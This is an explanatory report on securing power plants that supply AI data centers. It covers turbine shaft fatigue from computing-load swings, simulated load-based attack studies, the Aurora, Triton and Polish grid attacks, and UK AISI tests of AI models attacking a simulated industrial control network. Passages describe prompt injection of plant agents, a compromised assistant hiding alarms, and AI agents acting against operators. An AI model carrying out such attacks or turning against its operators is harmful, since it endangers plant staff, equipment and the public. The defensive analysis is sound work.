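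Independent evidence also points to slow adoption, though it mostly concerns grids. *AI for the Grid*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites International Energy Agency surveys in which 70% of grid operators used AI for planning and managing equipment, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as forecasting demand. The operators preferred software that advises. Power companies that want to go further have little regulatory guidance. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* found that by August 2026 no US state utility commission had specifically addressed the use of AI in utility operations, and only Arizona's had opened a formal examination.

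### Narrow controllers and language-model agents

Google's cooling software and the turbine tuners are narrow controllers that take in measurements and output values for a fixed list of settings. They don't read text, so prompt injection doesn't work on them, and they can't search for another way into the plant.

If its operators give it the access, a general language-model agent can read logs, manuals and messages, any of which may contain text from an attacker, and combine its tools in ways that nobody listed in advance. Its behavior is harder to predict even without an attacker. Koch notes that slight variation in an algorithm's answers may be fine for drafting a report but is a risk in a process plant.

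How much harm such an agent could do depends heavily on which tools it has. If it can reach the plant only through a form that accepts 12 numbers, and the local control system checks each number against limits the agent can't edit, it has no more power over the equipment than Google's cooling software had, whatever it intends. If it can log in to the workstation where engineers set those limits, they no longer constrain it. The 2025 government guidance on AI in industrial control covers how much authority to give such software.

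An agent that only advises can still do harm, because operators act on what it shows them. During a flood of alarms, a compromised assistant could put the most urgent one at the bottom of the list. The operator would still have full authority over the plant but wouldn't know that anything needed doing. Control rooms can reduce this risk by keeping the original alarm list on a separate screen, along with a few critical gauges whose readings don't pass through the AI.

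## Turbine damage from computing load

Google's cooling software can affect a pump only by sending it a setting, but a computing job can affect a generator without sending it anything, because the generator has to supply whatever power the servers draw. In August, Bloomberg's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) reported that cranks, which turn the back-and-forth motion of an engine's pistons into rotation, had come off small gas engines at data centers, and that turbines had cracked at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. The suspected cause is ordinary AI work, whose power demand rises and falls too fast for the equipment, and the article describes no attack.

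The evidence of damage is stronger for the engines than for the turbines at Colossus. Malik interviewed more than three dozen people in the power industry and related fields, and almost all of them said the physical strain was evident. Several described the broken cranks, though the article doesn't name them or the sites. The report of cracked turbines at Colossus comes from one unnamed person, and SpaceX did not respond to questions. The same person said batteries were installed to smooth the swings in load. Satellite images showing hundreds of Megapacks are consistent with this, but batteries have other uses at such a site. Malik doesn't say which part of the turbines cracked, or when. Heat and manufacturing faults also crack turbines, so it is uncertain whether computing load caused the damage in Memphis.

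Andrew Cunningham, who runs the British company GeoPura, said that turbines had cracked at much smaller data centers in the UK. GeoPura supplies hydrogen for fuel cells that smooth the power at some sites, so he has a commercial interest in the problem.

AI training strains generators because thousands of processors work in step. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a training job on 50,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. The job might draw 35 megawatts while the chips calculate and 7 megawatts while they exchange results. The drop takes milliseconds and can recur every few seconds. These swings can make a generator's whole shaft turn at the wrong speed, and they can also twist the shaft.

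### Frequency on an island

When the servers suddenly draw less power, the turbines briefly produce a surplus and speed up, and the frequency of the current rises with them. Just after the drop, the frequency changes at this rate:

df/dt = f0 · ΔP / (2 · H · S)

Here df/dt is the change in frequency per second, and f0 is the normal frequency, which is 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America. ΔP is the surplus of generation over load in megawatts, which is negative if the load jumps up. S is the combined rating of the running generators in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit close to the megawatt for this purpose. H, the inertia constant, is how many seconds the spinning machines could supply their full rating from their energy of motion alone, so H times S is the energy stored in the rotation. The 2 appears because that energy grows with the square of the speed, so a 1% rise in speed takes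 about 2% more energy.

Suppose H is 5 seconds and a job running on 300 megawatts of servers stops. On an island with 1,000 MVA of generators, the frequency starts to rise by 60 × 300 / (2 × 5 × 1,000), or 1.8 hertz per second. On a grid with 100,000 MVA, stopping the same job raises it by 0.018 hertz per second.

Jensen and colleagues give 59.9 to 60.1 hertz as the normal frequency range in the United States. At the rates above, the island would leave that range in about a twentieth of a second. The grid would take more than five seconds, which gives governors at many power plants time to start cutting fuel. Running off-speed can also make turbine blades vibrate. *Limiting the Impact of AI Data Centers on Fatigue Life* (Hossain, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) takes 1.5 hertz as the largest safe deviation, which the island would reach in 0.8 seconds if nothing responded.

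The formula gives only the initial rate, before governors and batteries react. Batteries and fuel cells, which don't spin, add nothing to H unless their control software imitates inertia. An island that replaces turbines with batteries therefore responds faster but has less natural resistance to change.

Large frequency errors usually end in a trip, in which a protective relay opens a breaker. Benson and Surbella note in *The Power Problem Behind AI* that a trip at a site disconnected from the grid affects only the data center, while one on a grid can spread. The trip is expensive, but it may prevent damage to the machines. Shaft fatigue is harder to detect because it can build up while the frequency stays within its limits.

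### Shaft fatigue

A large turbine generator is a row of heavy wheels on one long shaft. These include the turbine stages, the generator's rotor and often an exciter, which supplies current for the rotor's magnets. Steel is slightly springy, so when the load on the generator changes, the sections of shaft between the wheels twist and spring back. Every shaft has a few natural frequencies at which it twists most easily. If the load rises and falls at one of them, each push comes as the shaft is already moving that way, and the twist grows. This is called resonance, and it also explains why small, well-timed pushes send a child on a swing higher. Shafts lose very little energy as they twist, so a twisting oscillation takes 4 to 30 seconds to fall to about a third of its size (its time constant), according to Hossain and colleagues.

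Repeated twisting causes fatigue, in which tiny changes in the steel grow into cracks. Engineers measure it by loading samples repeatedly and counting the cycles until the samples break. Below a certain stress, called the endurance limit, practically no damage occurs however long the test runs. Above it, every cycle uses up part of the shaft's life, and engineers commonly estimate the damage by adding up those parts. If a shaft lasts 10 million cycles at a given stress, each cycle uses one ten-millionth of its life. At 16 hertz, 10 million cycles take about 7 days.

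Those days don't have to be consecutive. A few hours of twisting this month and a few more next month count toward the same total. The operators' usual readings of power, temperature and frequency could look normal throughout.

Hossain and colleagues cite the Mohave power station in southern California, where a shaft system failed in 1970 and again in 1971 after electrical oscillations in the transmission network resonated with it. The failures are firm evidence that a disturbance can destroy a shaft through the power lines alone, although neither involved an AI load or an attacker.

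Two simulation studies from 2026 estimate how small a swing would be dangerous. Hossain and colleagues, at Penn State and Tesla, modeled the shaft of each generator and calculated the largest change in electrical output that would keep every section of the shaft below its fatigue limit. For the two generators in their smaller test grid, that change was just over 1% of the generator's rating. Tesla helped pay for the research and sells batteries that smooth such swings.

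Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote *DC-TORQ* with funding from ISO New England, the region's grid operator, and used shaft data from three real generating units. They placed one data center on a test grid with ten generators and varied the frequency of the swings in its power demand from 15 to 35 hertz. The grid could tolerate swings of hundreds of megawatts or more at most frequencies, but only 1.17 megawatts at the worst one, near 22 hertz. The 1.17 megawatt figure depends on an assumed fatigue limit of a tenth of the unit torque in their model. The worst shaft twisting was also more than four times as strong with the data center connected at some points as at others.

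An island's own plant has to absorb every swing in load that its batteries don't. If the 1% figure held for a 1,000-megawatt island, its load could swing by only about 10 megawatts at the shafts' most sensitive frequency. Hossain and colleagues assume that an unrestrained AI data center's load varies by 25% of its rating, although that variation is spread over many frequencies. The small turbines at Southaven have different shafts from the machines in these models, so their limits could be higher or lower. Engineers would have to measure or calculate the limits for each type of turbine.

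Loads that are each safe alone can also be dangerous in combination. In a larger test grid, Hossain and colleagues gave each of 12 data centers the largest power swing that would have been safe on its own, between 35 and 84 megawatts. The combined effect on one generator was three times its limit, and they calculated that its shaft would break. To protect every shaft, each site had to keep its swings to between 6 and 13 megawatts. A campus whose data halls belong to different customers could have the same problem on a smaller scale.

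### What an attacker would need

*Bit2Watt*, *Rented Oscillations* and *AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks* (Yu, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) all include an attacker, which neither fatigue study does. AIDC stands for AI data center, and a microgrid is a small power system that can have its own generation. The three papers make very different assumptions about how much of the computing the attacker controls.

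| Study | Attacker | Share of the machines | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bit2Watt* | An ordinary paying customer | 1,000 synchronized GPUs, about a quarter of the load on a 1-megawatt system | Simulation, and a hardware test with six GPUs on an 8-kilowatt system |
| *Rented Oscillations* | A customer with forged identities | A large share, and the whole site in the worst case | GPU measurements, a supercomputer test, and real servers linked to a simulated grid |
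| Yu and colleagues | A user of the AI service who has also broken into the solar inverters | None, but the user's requests change the site's load by up to 15% | Simulation |
| Hossain and colleagues | None | The load of each whole site swings | Simulation |
| Tang and colleagues | None | The load of the whole site swings | Simulation |

*Bit2Watt* concerns solar inverters, which convert the panels' direct current into alternating current, and its local model has no turbines. With 90% of the local supply coming through inverters, the simulated attack raised current distortion to 46.8%, against a recommended maximum of 13%. The damping ratio, which measures how quickly an oscillation dies away, fell to −0.27, and a negative value means that the oscillation grows. The effect was milder in the hardware test, where ripple inside the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) rose from 0.45% to 2.82%,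 still above the suggested limit. These results are most relevant to islands that rely on batteries or fuel cells, since those also need inverters.

*Rented Oscillations* argues that an attack like this would probably not reach far, because *Bit2Watt* relies on very fast changes in load and the data center's own power electronics absorb most of them. The *Bit2Watt* measurements partly support this objection. The servers' power supplies removed much of the fast variation, but the UPS converted some of what remained into slower distortion and passed it upstream.

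*Rented Oscillations* therefore looks at slower swings. In one test, the team ran a coordinated load, with permission, on part of one of the world's 20 most powerful supercomputers. The voltage at their own laboratory, about a kilometer away on the same substation, moved up and down by 0.2 volts in time with the computing. The effect was very small, and the team had only a small share of the machine, which also has batteries and flywheels to steady its load. But the test shows on real equipment that a computing job can affect the voltage in other buildings through the power supply.

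For the larger test, the team connected 20 real servers to a simulated model of the Saudi grid and scaled up their 9-kilowatt load to represent a 1,000-megawatt data center. The simulated attacker controlled all 20 servers. The load swung between about 820 and 1,100 megawatts, with brief peaks well outside that range, and the frequency of a nearby generator swung with it. In a separate simulation on a standard test grid, large swings pushed the generators' stabilizing controls to their limits. One generator then responded about nine times as strongly as the usual analysis predicted, though the researchers had reduced its inertia to make the effect easier to see.

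None of these attack studies shows a customer breaking a turbine shaft. In the *Rented Oscillations* measurements, a GPU's power stopped following the intended pattern above about 5 hertz, while the shafts in the New England data resonate between 19 and 30 hertz. This attacker is therefore a clearer threat to the stability of a power system than to shafts like those. A plant's owner couldn't rely on this gap as a safety margin, because shafts differ and servers are not the only source of oscillation on a site. Tang and colleagues mention a measured oscillation at 23 hertz in work on large electronic loads.

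Yu and colleagues' attack requires a network connection to the power equipment. The attacker slightly changes the solar inverters' control settings and sends unusually computation-heavy requests to the AI service. At the operating point the researchers examined most closely, the system became unstable only when both steps were combined. Over five simulated days, the attack was very likely to work in only 41 of 7,200 minutes. During an attack in one of those periods, the frequency of the 50-hertz system ranged from 37.8 to 61.35 hertz. During an attack at another time, it stayed between 49.79 and 50.65 hertz.

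Protecting the inverter settings would have stopped the attack, which is encouraging for defenders. However, the researchers let the load vary by only 15%, and a customer who controls a whole site could vary it by much more.

Rental companies limit how many machines one customer may take, which is why the attacker in *Rented Oscillations* needs false identities. But a single customer already uses all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, so the study's worst case is the normal arrangement there. An attacker would have to take over that customer's job scheduler, and an AI agent that manages training runs might already have access to it.

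Large swings can also arise at a shared site by accident. In the *Rented Oscillations* model, a site's power draw swung by 12% of its average load when its many training jobs ran at widely different rhythms. When three big jobs at similar rhythms made up 40% of the demand, the swing was 29%, although nobody had coordinated them. A single job that filled the site produced a swing of 58%. An operator therefore can't tell from the size of a large swing whether anyone intended it.

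### Ways to smooth the load

Batteries are the most direct remedy, charging when the servers' demand drops and discharging when it jumps. But this repeated cycling wears them out. The Uptime Institute, which advises data centers on reliability, and others told Malik that operators have sometimes had to replace the batteries within months or even weeks.

The position of the batteries also matters. One large installation beside the plant can protect the turbines, but the power swings still pass through all the wiring between the installation and the servers. Jensen and colleagues add that a single installation creates a single point of failure. Their design, EasyRider, puts a small battery at each rack of servers, behind a filter made of coils and capacitors. The filter handles changes lasting up to about 50 milliseconds, and the battery handles longer ones. A 10-kilowatt prototype turned an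 80% drop in the rack's power into a gradual decline over about half a minute. Nobody has yet shown that the design works across a gigawatt campus.

Grid-forming compensators do a similar job for a whole site. They combine a power converter with supercapacitors, which store less energy than batteries but release it very quickly, and their controls imitate the inertia of a spinning machine. *Grid-Forming E-STATCOMs for Stable Integration of Large-Scale Data Centers* (Bana, Zakkia and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which one largely absorbed a 5-hertz oscillation before it reached the grid. Most of the team works for Hitachi Energy, which makes such equipment. The simulated device left load changes slower than about one cycle every 100 seconds to the grid or to batteries. The team assumed a generous amount of storage and did not work out how much a real site would need.

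Utilities and grid operators have begun to limit how much and how quickly a large customer's load may vary. The Texas operator, ERCOT, has proposed that such a load should not repeatedly change by more than 10 megawatts within any 5 seconds. A data center could obey that rule while its load swings at more than four times the amplitude that Tang and colleagues found tolerable at the worst frequency in their study. But applying the strictest limit at every frequency would forbid much harmless variation. Hossain and colleagues complain that the industry has given no solid justification for its limits. An islanded site has no utility to impose a limit, so its owner has to set one for the site's own turbines.

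Operators can also smooth power demand by changing the computation itself. One method is filler computation, in which GPUs do useless arithmetic during pauses in the real work to keep their power use high. This needs no new equipment but wastes electricity. *Rented Oscillations* proposes timing jobs so that one is busy while another pauses. In the test with 20 servers, this cut the swing by 84%. The staggered timing can slow some jobs because they all have to keep to a common rhythm. In a simulation with two data centers in different cities, one job ran 6% slower.

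Timing changes only work if someone notices the swing and finds its source. In another simulation, the *Rented Oscillations* method ranked all 3,455 servers responsible for an oscillation ahead of the other 1,585. The method can't show whether a swing was deliberate, because an inefficient but legitimate training job can look exactly like an attack. Very fast swings are harder to find because rack power meters like those in the *Bit2Watt* tests take about one reading per second, which averages the swings out. Dedicated electrical sensors did much better.

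### When the smoothing software is compromised

Jensen and colleagues warn that if the software behind filler computation fails, the swings in load pass directly to the power system. They are describing faults, but a compromise would have the same effect, because whoever controls the program can switch the filler off. The same program could also be used to make the load less steady by adding work at the wrong moments.

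How much protection is left depends on where each piece of software runs. Filler computation is often part of the customer's own training program, so a malicious customer with only ordinary access can leave it out. The operator changes the timing of jobs, and a customer can't normally interfere with that. But the operator does this through the job scheduler, so it offers no protection against an intruder or an AI agent that controls the scheduler. Batteries that wait for a software command have the same weakness if the command comes from the computing network. Jensen and colleagues note that these batteries can also respond too slowly, because a rack's monitoring may take up to a second to register a change in load.

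Power smoothing still works after an attacker compromises the servers if it reacts directly to the electrical current. A coil or capacitor has no software to corrupt. In EasyRider, electronic circuits control the battery's response to a sudden change, and software only keeps the battery at a suitable level of charge. An intruder in that software might still be able to leave the battery too full to absorb the next drop in demand or too empty to cover the next jump. The filter would keep working, but only against the briefest changes.

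Grid-forming compensators depend on control software throughout. Even their inertia is a setting, so an attacker could change it over a network, which isn't possible with a steel rotor. The attacker that Yu and colleagues describe alters inverter settings that include inertia and damping. A site that relies on a compensator should therefore protect the compensator's controls as strictly as the turbine's, with no route to them from the servers. CI Fortify, covered in a later case, deals with this kind of network isolation.

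### Shaft monitors and fixed trip settings

Sensors at two points along a shaft can measure how much the section between them twists. A monitor can then estimate how much of the shaft's life the twisting has used, and a relay can disconnect the machine if the twisting goes on too long. In Tang and colleagues' simulation, the strongest oscillation took about 20 seconds to build up fully, which would give a relay time to act. The monitor has to be installed from the start, or its estimate will leave out earlier damage. The relay protects the turbine by taking it out of service, which on an island may also shut down the computers.

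It may be better to disconnect the load causing the oscillations. Southern Company, a utility in the southeastern United States, requires large customers to be disconnected automatically if their oscillations persist. An island could do the same with relays on the cables to each data hall. Each relay would measure the current itself and open its breaker when the swings exceeded the turbines' limits, whatever the scheduler reported. The relays protect against a compromised scheduler only if nobody on the computing side can change their settings, including the site's own administrators and any AI agent working for them. The simplest way to ensure this is to require a technician to change the settings at the relay.

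It is difficult to set the relay tightly enough to protect the shaft from wear without normal training jobs tripping it. An attacker could also trip the relay deliberately to stop other customers' work, though this is still better than a broken turbine.

Disconnecting too much at once would recreate the original problem. If the relays dropped 300 megawatts together on the 1,000-MVA island, its frequency would again start rising by 1.8 hertz per second. A sudden disconnection can disturb even a large grid, as the loss of 1,500 megawatts of data center load in Virginia showed in 2024. Relays that drop one hall at a time, starting with the one whose load is swinging most, would give the governors time to respond. If each hall draws 30 megawatts, dropping the first would make the frequency rise by only 0.18 hertz per second.

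## Attacks on generators and safety systems: Aurora, Triton and Poland

The attacks through computing load exist only in simulations and small tests. Attacks by command, in which someone takes over a plant's operational technology (OT) and sends it commands, have a longer history. In 2007 a US government laboratory deliberately wrecked a generator this way. In 2017 intruders got into the safety system of a Saudi refinery, and in December 2025 others attacked wind farms, solar farms and two heating plants in Poland. Investigators found signs of AI only in a clumsy script used against a Polish manufacturer, so together these cases show what people could already do without AI.

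### Aurora

Two sources of alternating current can be connected safely only if their voltages are the same size and rise and fall together, or are "in phase". When a breaker disconnects a running generator from the grid, the generator loses its load, speeds up and drifts out of phase. If the breaker then closes, the grid pulls the generator back into phase. Because the grid has far more rotating mass, nearly all the movement happens in the generator, violently twisting its shaft.

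The Idaho National Laboratory tested this in March 2007 on a 27-ton generator driven by a large diesel engine. According to EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, the testers repeatedly opened the breaker and closed it out of phase until the stress damaged the generator. A video shows the generator jolting and throwing off small pieces of the coupling that joined it to the engine.

Some critics said the laboratory had switched off the generator's protection. Control Global's *Misconceptions about Aurora* denies this. Independent consultants had set up the protection to industry standards, and it included vibration sensors and relays that check whether the generator and the grid are in phase. But such relays tolerate small, brief mismatches, because otherwise ordinary fluctuations would keep disconnecting the generator. The Aurora method does its damage within that tolerance. The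 operator knew about the test but saw no effect on the grid until the generator was destroyed.

The breaker opened and closed as it would on legitimate commands, and only the sequence of commands was harmful. Luo and colleagues had a milder form of this problem with chillers and solved it with a rule against frequent switching.

The hardware fix is a device that detects the mismatch directly. Battelle Energy Alliance, which runs the Idaho laboratory, patented a *Method for protecting an electric generator* that compares a signal from the generator with a reference signal and disconnects the generator if the two are out of phase. The patent's summary doesn't mention Aurora, but it addresses the same hazard. The device works no matter who sent the command, as long as the sender can't change its settings.

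It is less clear how many plants have installed such protection. Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* (2020) was still calling for quick action 13 years after the test. It also argues that Aurora is a gap in relay protection and involves no malware, so antivirus software can't close it.

The gap matters at sites like Abilene and Colossus 2, where a microgrid controller may need to disconnect from the grid during a fault and reconnect afterwards. An Aurora attack requires the same ability to disconnect and reconnect. An islanded site has no grid to reconnect to, but its generators still have to stay in phase with each other. If one turbine rejoined 58 others out of phase, it would take most of the shock because it has much less inertia than the others combined.

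### Triton

In 2017, intruders installed malware called Triton in the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical refinery. The system used Triconex controllers, made by the French company Schneider Electric. In 2022 the US Department of Justice published charges against Evgeny Gladkikh, an employee of a Russian state research institute. Fortune (2022) reports that the institute belongs to the Russian Ministry of Defense and that the hacking took place between May and September 2017.

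The intruders started on the refinery's office network and moved from there into its industrial systems, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*. Arabian Reseller's *US Charges Four Russian Cyber Attackers Targeting Critical Infrastructure* (2022) lists what the indictment says Gladkikh studied along the way, including the safety logs, the results of past safety exercises, the emergency response plan and the exact model of the safety controllers. He also put backdoors on computers in the distributed control system, which controls the plant. One of those computers controlled burners and sulfur recovery, a process that handles hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous and flammable gas.

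The intruders therefore had access to both the equipment that could cause an accident and the equipment meant to stop one. The Justice Department says Triton would have made the safety system appear to be working normally while the intruders damaged the refinery or injured people nearby.

The *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) explains that when Triton tried to reprogram the refinery's safety controllers, a check on their code failed and they began a safe shutdown. Engineers build safety systems to stop the process when the systems can't confirm that it is safe, so the malware's fault led to an outage rather than an explosion. The design was good, but the refinery was also lucky, because better-written malware might have passed the check.

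An article reposted by InfoSec News says the refinery's staff blamed the first of two shutdowns, in June, on a mechanical fault. They called in investigators only after the second, in August, so the intruders kept their access for about two more months.

A physical key should have prevented the reprogramming. Each Triconex controller has a key switch on its front panel, which is supposed to block changes to the program unless the key is in the "program" position. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that the industrial security company Dragos found the switch was in that position during the attack. The safety system was also connected to the refinery's operations network, contrary to recommended practice.

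According to the podcast Darknet Diaries, staff had left six controllers in program mode out of laziness, because the controllers were a ten-minute walk from the control room. Staff at any site that changes its settings often will be tempted to do the same. A new on-site plant is a likely example, because its engineers may still be adjusting the turbines to suit the computing load.

The refinery had a separate safety system, but separate hardware does not make a safety system independent unless the way people change its program is independent too. Schneider Electric told customers to isolate the safety controllers, their network and the terminals that program them from the rest of the plant, and to remove the key when nobody is using it. An AI agent that obtained every password on the site would still need someone to turn that key. The key does much less against an insider, who may be allowed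 to use it.

This kind of independence protects people and machines, but not the supply of power. An intruder who can't defeat a safety system may still be able to trigger it and shut down the plant. Owners should accept that risk, because weakening the safety system to avoid unwanted shutdowns would endanger lives to save computing time.

### Poland

On December 29, 2025, during snow and hard frost, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The most detailed account is the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team. The attackers asked for no ransom, and CERT Polska compares their actions to arson.

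At the wind and solar farms, the attackers targeted the substations that connect each farm to the grid. Every site had a firewall that accepted remote logins from the internet with only a password, and companies in the industry often use the same passwords at several sites. Behind the firewall, many devices still had their default passwords. The grid company monitors and controls each substation through remote terminal units, which the attackers damaged by loading corrupted software or deleting files. At two sites they also disabled protective relays.

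The farms kept generating power, although the grid company could no longer see or control them. SecurityWeek's *ICS Devices Bricked Following Russia-Linked Intrusion Into Polish Power Grid* explains that most industrial devices stay in their last state when they lose communication. CERT Polska says the attackers' level of access also put generation at risk.

Some safeguards were available but not used, as with the key at the refinery. Some of the terminal units could check that new software came from the manufacturer, but nobody had turned the check on. The check also had a flaw that could have let the attackers bypass it. The relays' vulnerable account would have been disabled automatically if the installers had followed the maker's instructions.

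The large heat plant did better. Intruders had been active in its network since at least March, though CERT Polska couldn't confirm that it was the same group throughout. They stole administrator accounts and used them to send a wiper, a program that destroys data, to the plant's computers. Security software detected the wiper when it began changing decoy files and stopped it on more than 100 machines. The attackers tried a modified version the same day, which also failed, but they destroyed some data on server disks by another method.

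CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out what happened at a second, smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reports that the attackers stopped the controllers of its steam turbine and water treatment system and locked the staff out with new passwords. The turbine shut down. Staff at first assumed that one of the contractors doing maintenance at the time had made a mistake.

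The attackers reached the heat plant through a wind farm. They took over the wind farm's firewall and then a mobile router, which gave them access to a private mobile network that the grid company used to communicate with many sites. The heat plant had a controller on the same network that still used its factory password, and the attackers used it to reach the plant's OT. They had also tried to log in to the plant's main firewall and failed each time, but the plant trusted the mobile connection because the network was private.

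A data center's power plant could easily have a similar way in. The turbine rental company, the battery supplier and the utility may each want their own connection for monitoring, and these connections might not appear on the site's network plan. CERT Polska advises plants to trust a private mobile network no more than the internet if they can't check how it is set up. It found that the fault in the Polish case, which let any device on the network contact any other, was common in Poland.

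### Who attacked Poland, and how close it came

CERT Polska concluded that one attacker was behind all the incidents in its first report. The servers and routers used in the attack overlapped with those of a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra and others call Berserk Bear or Dragonfly. The antivirus company ESET attributed the wiper, with medium confidence, to Sandworm, a different group with links to Russian military intelligence. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* (2026) attributes the attack, with moderate confidence, to a group the company calls Electrum, which overlaps with Sandworm. CERT Polska saw some of the same similarities to Sandworm's tools but thought them too general to show that Sandworm was responsible.

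In July 2026 the British government and the EU blamed Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* and the European Union's *Cyber / Russia* give no technical evidence. The attributions may not conflict, because ESET attributed only the wiper and allowed that another group could have broken in first. CERT Polska did not say who attacked the smaller heat plant, but the attackers were probably the same people, given their route through the wind farm and the way they reset the equipment.

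Assessments of the danger also differ. The British government says 500,000 people could have lost electricity. CERT Polska says the large plant supplies heat to nearly that many customers, and that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilized the Polish grid that day. However, Zero Day's *Attack Against Poland's Grid Disrupted Communication Devices at About 30 Sites* reports that Dragos thought a sudden loss of that much generation could disturb the frequency enough to make other systems fail, though it expected local outages, not a national one. CERT Polska's assessment of grid stability deserves more weight because it rests on analyses of the Polish grid at the time of the attack.

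### Lost supply, broken equipment and danger to life

| Event | Supply | Equipment | Danger to life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not at stake in the test | One generator wrecked | Flying parts, at a test site |
| Triton | Refinery shut down twice | No damage reported | Severe if an accident had followed |
| Polish wind and solar farms | Generation continued | Control devices damaged, some beyond repair | None reported |
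| Large Polish heat plant | Uninterrupted | Some data destroyed | Loss of heat in winter, if the attack had worked |
| Smaller Polish heat plant | Turbine stopped briefly, customers unaffected | One controller ruined | Loss of heat in winter, if the outage had lasted |

An attack can cause severe harm of one kind in the table and little of another. Triton is the most frightening of these cases, although no one has reported that it broke anything. Aurora destroyed a large machine without disturbing the grid enough for the grid's operator to notice.

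Recovery was quickest where the attackers had only stopped equipment. At the smaller Polish plant, staff began restoring the controllers about half an hour after the attack hit, while the intruders were still in the network. The staff reset the controllers and reloaded the control programs from backups. This kept the outage short but erased the controllers' logs, which investigators later needed. To restart quickly without losing that record, a plant has to keep copies of its logs elsewhere, out of an intruder's reach.

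The Saudi refinery was down for several days, according to Industrial Cyber's *Multiple intrusions conducted by Russian hackers against US, international energy sector organizations*. At the Polish farms, according to Dragos, engineers developed a way to repair the damaged terminal units, but some were too badly damaged to restore on site, which helps explain why recovery varied. Such devices are small and fairly easy to replace if the owner has spares.

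A wrecked turbine is much worse, because the wait for a new one is two to four years according to POWER and five to seven according to EnergyTech. Large transformers are also built to order, and buyers in recent years have often waited two years or more. A repair, a spare or a rented machine could restore power sooner. Southaven's trailer-mounted turbines are easier to replace this way, since a rental company may have another 22-megawatt unit but is unlikely to have a 380-megawatt one.

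### Rare and hard?

Attacks like these are rare and difficult. One of the three was a test staged by the machine's owners, and the intruders in the other two didn't destroy a turbine or kill anyone. But attackers did cause a blackout in Ukraine in 2015. Zero Day recounts that they opened breakers, then damaged communication devices so that operators couldn't close the breakers remotely. They attacked a transmission substation there the following year.

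The difficulty of an attack depends on the attacker's goal. Control Global's 2020 article says any competent engineer who specializes in power system protection could use public information to cause an Aurora event. Few engineers have this specialty, but they work at utilities, equipment makers and contractors worldwide. The engineer would also need control of the right breaker, which the laboratory's testers had from the start.

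Triton required far more expertise and support. Its makers had to understand an uncommon safety controller well enough to alter its internal software, and they had the backing of a state institute. They still made a mistake that exposed the attack. The US Department of Justice says they later researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to hack the company that owned them.

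The Polish attacks mixed simple steps with specialized ones. Logging in with a factory password takes no skill, and part of the attack ran automatically. But Dragos told SecurityWeek that disabling so many terminal units took knowledge of how the sites had set them up, and that a more damaging attack would have needed custom preparation for each one. Dragos also thought the operation looked rushed. At the smaller heat plant, the intruders spent about a week studying the network and then stopped a turbine without any malware that investigators have identified.

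CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote much of the wiper used against the manufacturer. The program overwrote only parts of each file, apparently to save time, but this was slower than overwriting everything. This is poor evidence that AI made the attackers more capable. Experiments with newer models address more directly whether AI can do so.

The attackers in Saudi Arabia and Poland spent much of their effort getting access and learning how the plants worked. A turbine technician, or an AI agent with the manuals and a login, would start with about as much access and knowledge as the Triton intruders had after months of work.

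## Tests of AI models: a simulated plant attack and a server-room emergency

An AI agent with a plant login could deliberately cause harm on its own only if it had the skill to attack the equipment and was willing to act against its operators. When an intruder directs the model, skill matters more because the intruder chooses the goal. Researchers test skill and willingness separately. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has measured models' skill at attacking a simulated plant, and Anthropic ran the best-known experiment on willingness.

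### Cooling Tower

AISI tests hacking skill on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks. In spring 2026 it had two. The Last Ones imitates a corporate network. A full attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system and some ordinary IT.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes April tests of an Anthropic model then available only to selected organizations. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, but it didn't finish Cooling Tower. It got stuck on the IT sections, so AISI warned that the failure doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking operational technology (OT). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 didn't finish Cooling Tower either, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models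 in UK cyber evaluation*.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. It was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10. The improvement took about a month and came without a new model release, so a plant owner who only watched for new models would have missed it.

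With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a high rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.3, five attempts give an 83% chance.

That calculation assumes a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker, which was true on AISI's ranges. The networks were small, nobody was defending them, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. At a defended plant, the first failure might alert the staff, who could lock the intruder out before the second attempt. Security software did much of this at the large Polish heat plant. AISI says its results don't show how well the models would do against defended, real-world systems.

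AISI also gave the model initial access to the network. The test was therefore easier than an attack from outside, but it fairly represents an attack by an insider or by an AI agent that already has a login. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. AISI expects the model would have done better with a higher limit.

AISI separately tracks how quickly these skills are growing by estimating the longest hacking task, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model can complete four times out of five. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, though the measure is imprecise for models this strong because only six of its tasks take eight hours or more.

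### Real controllers and a robotic arm

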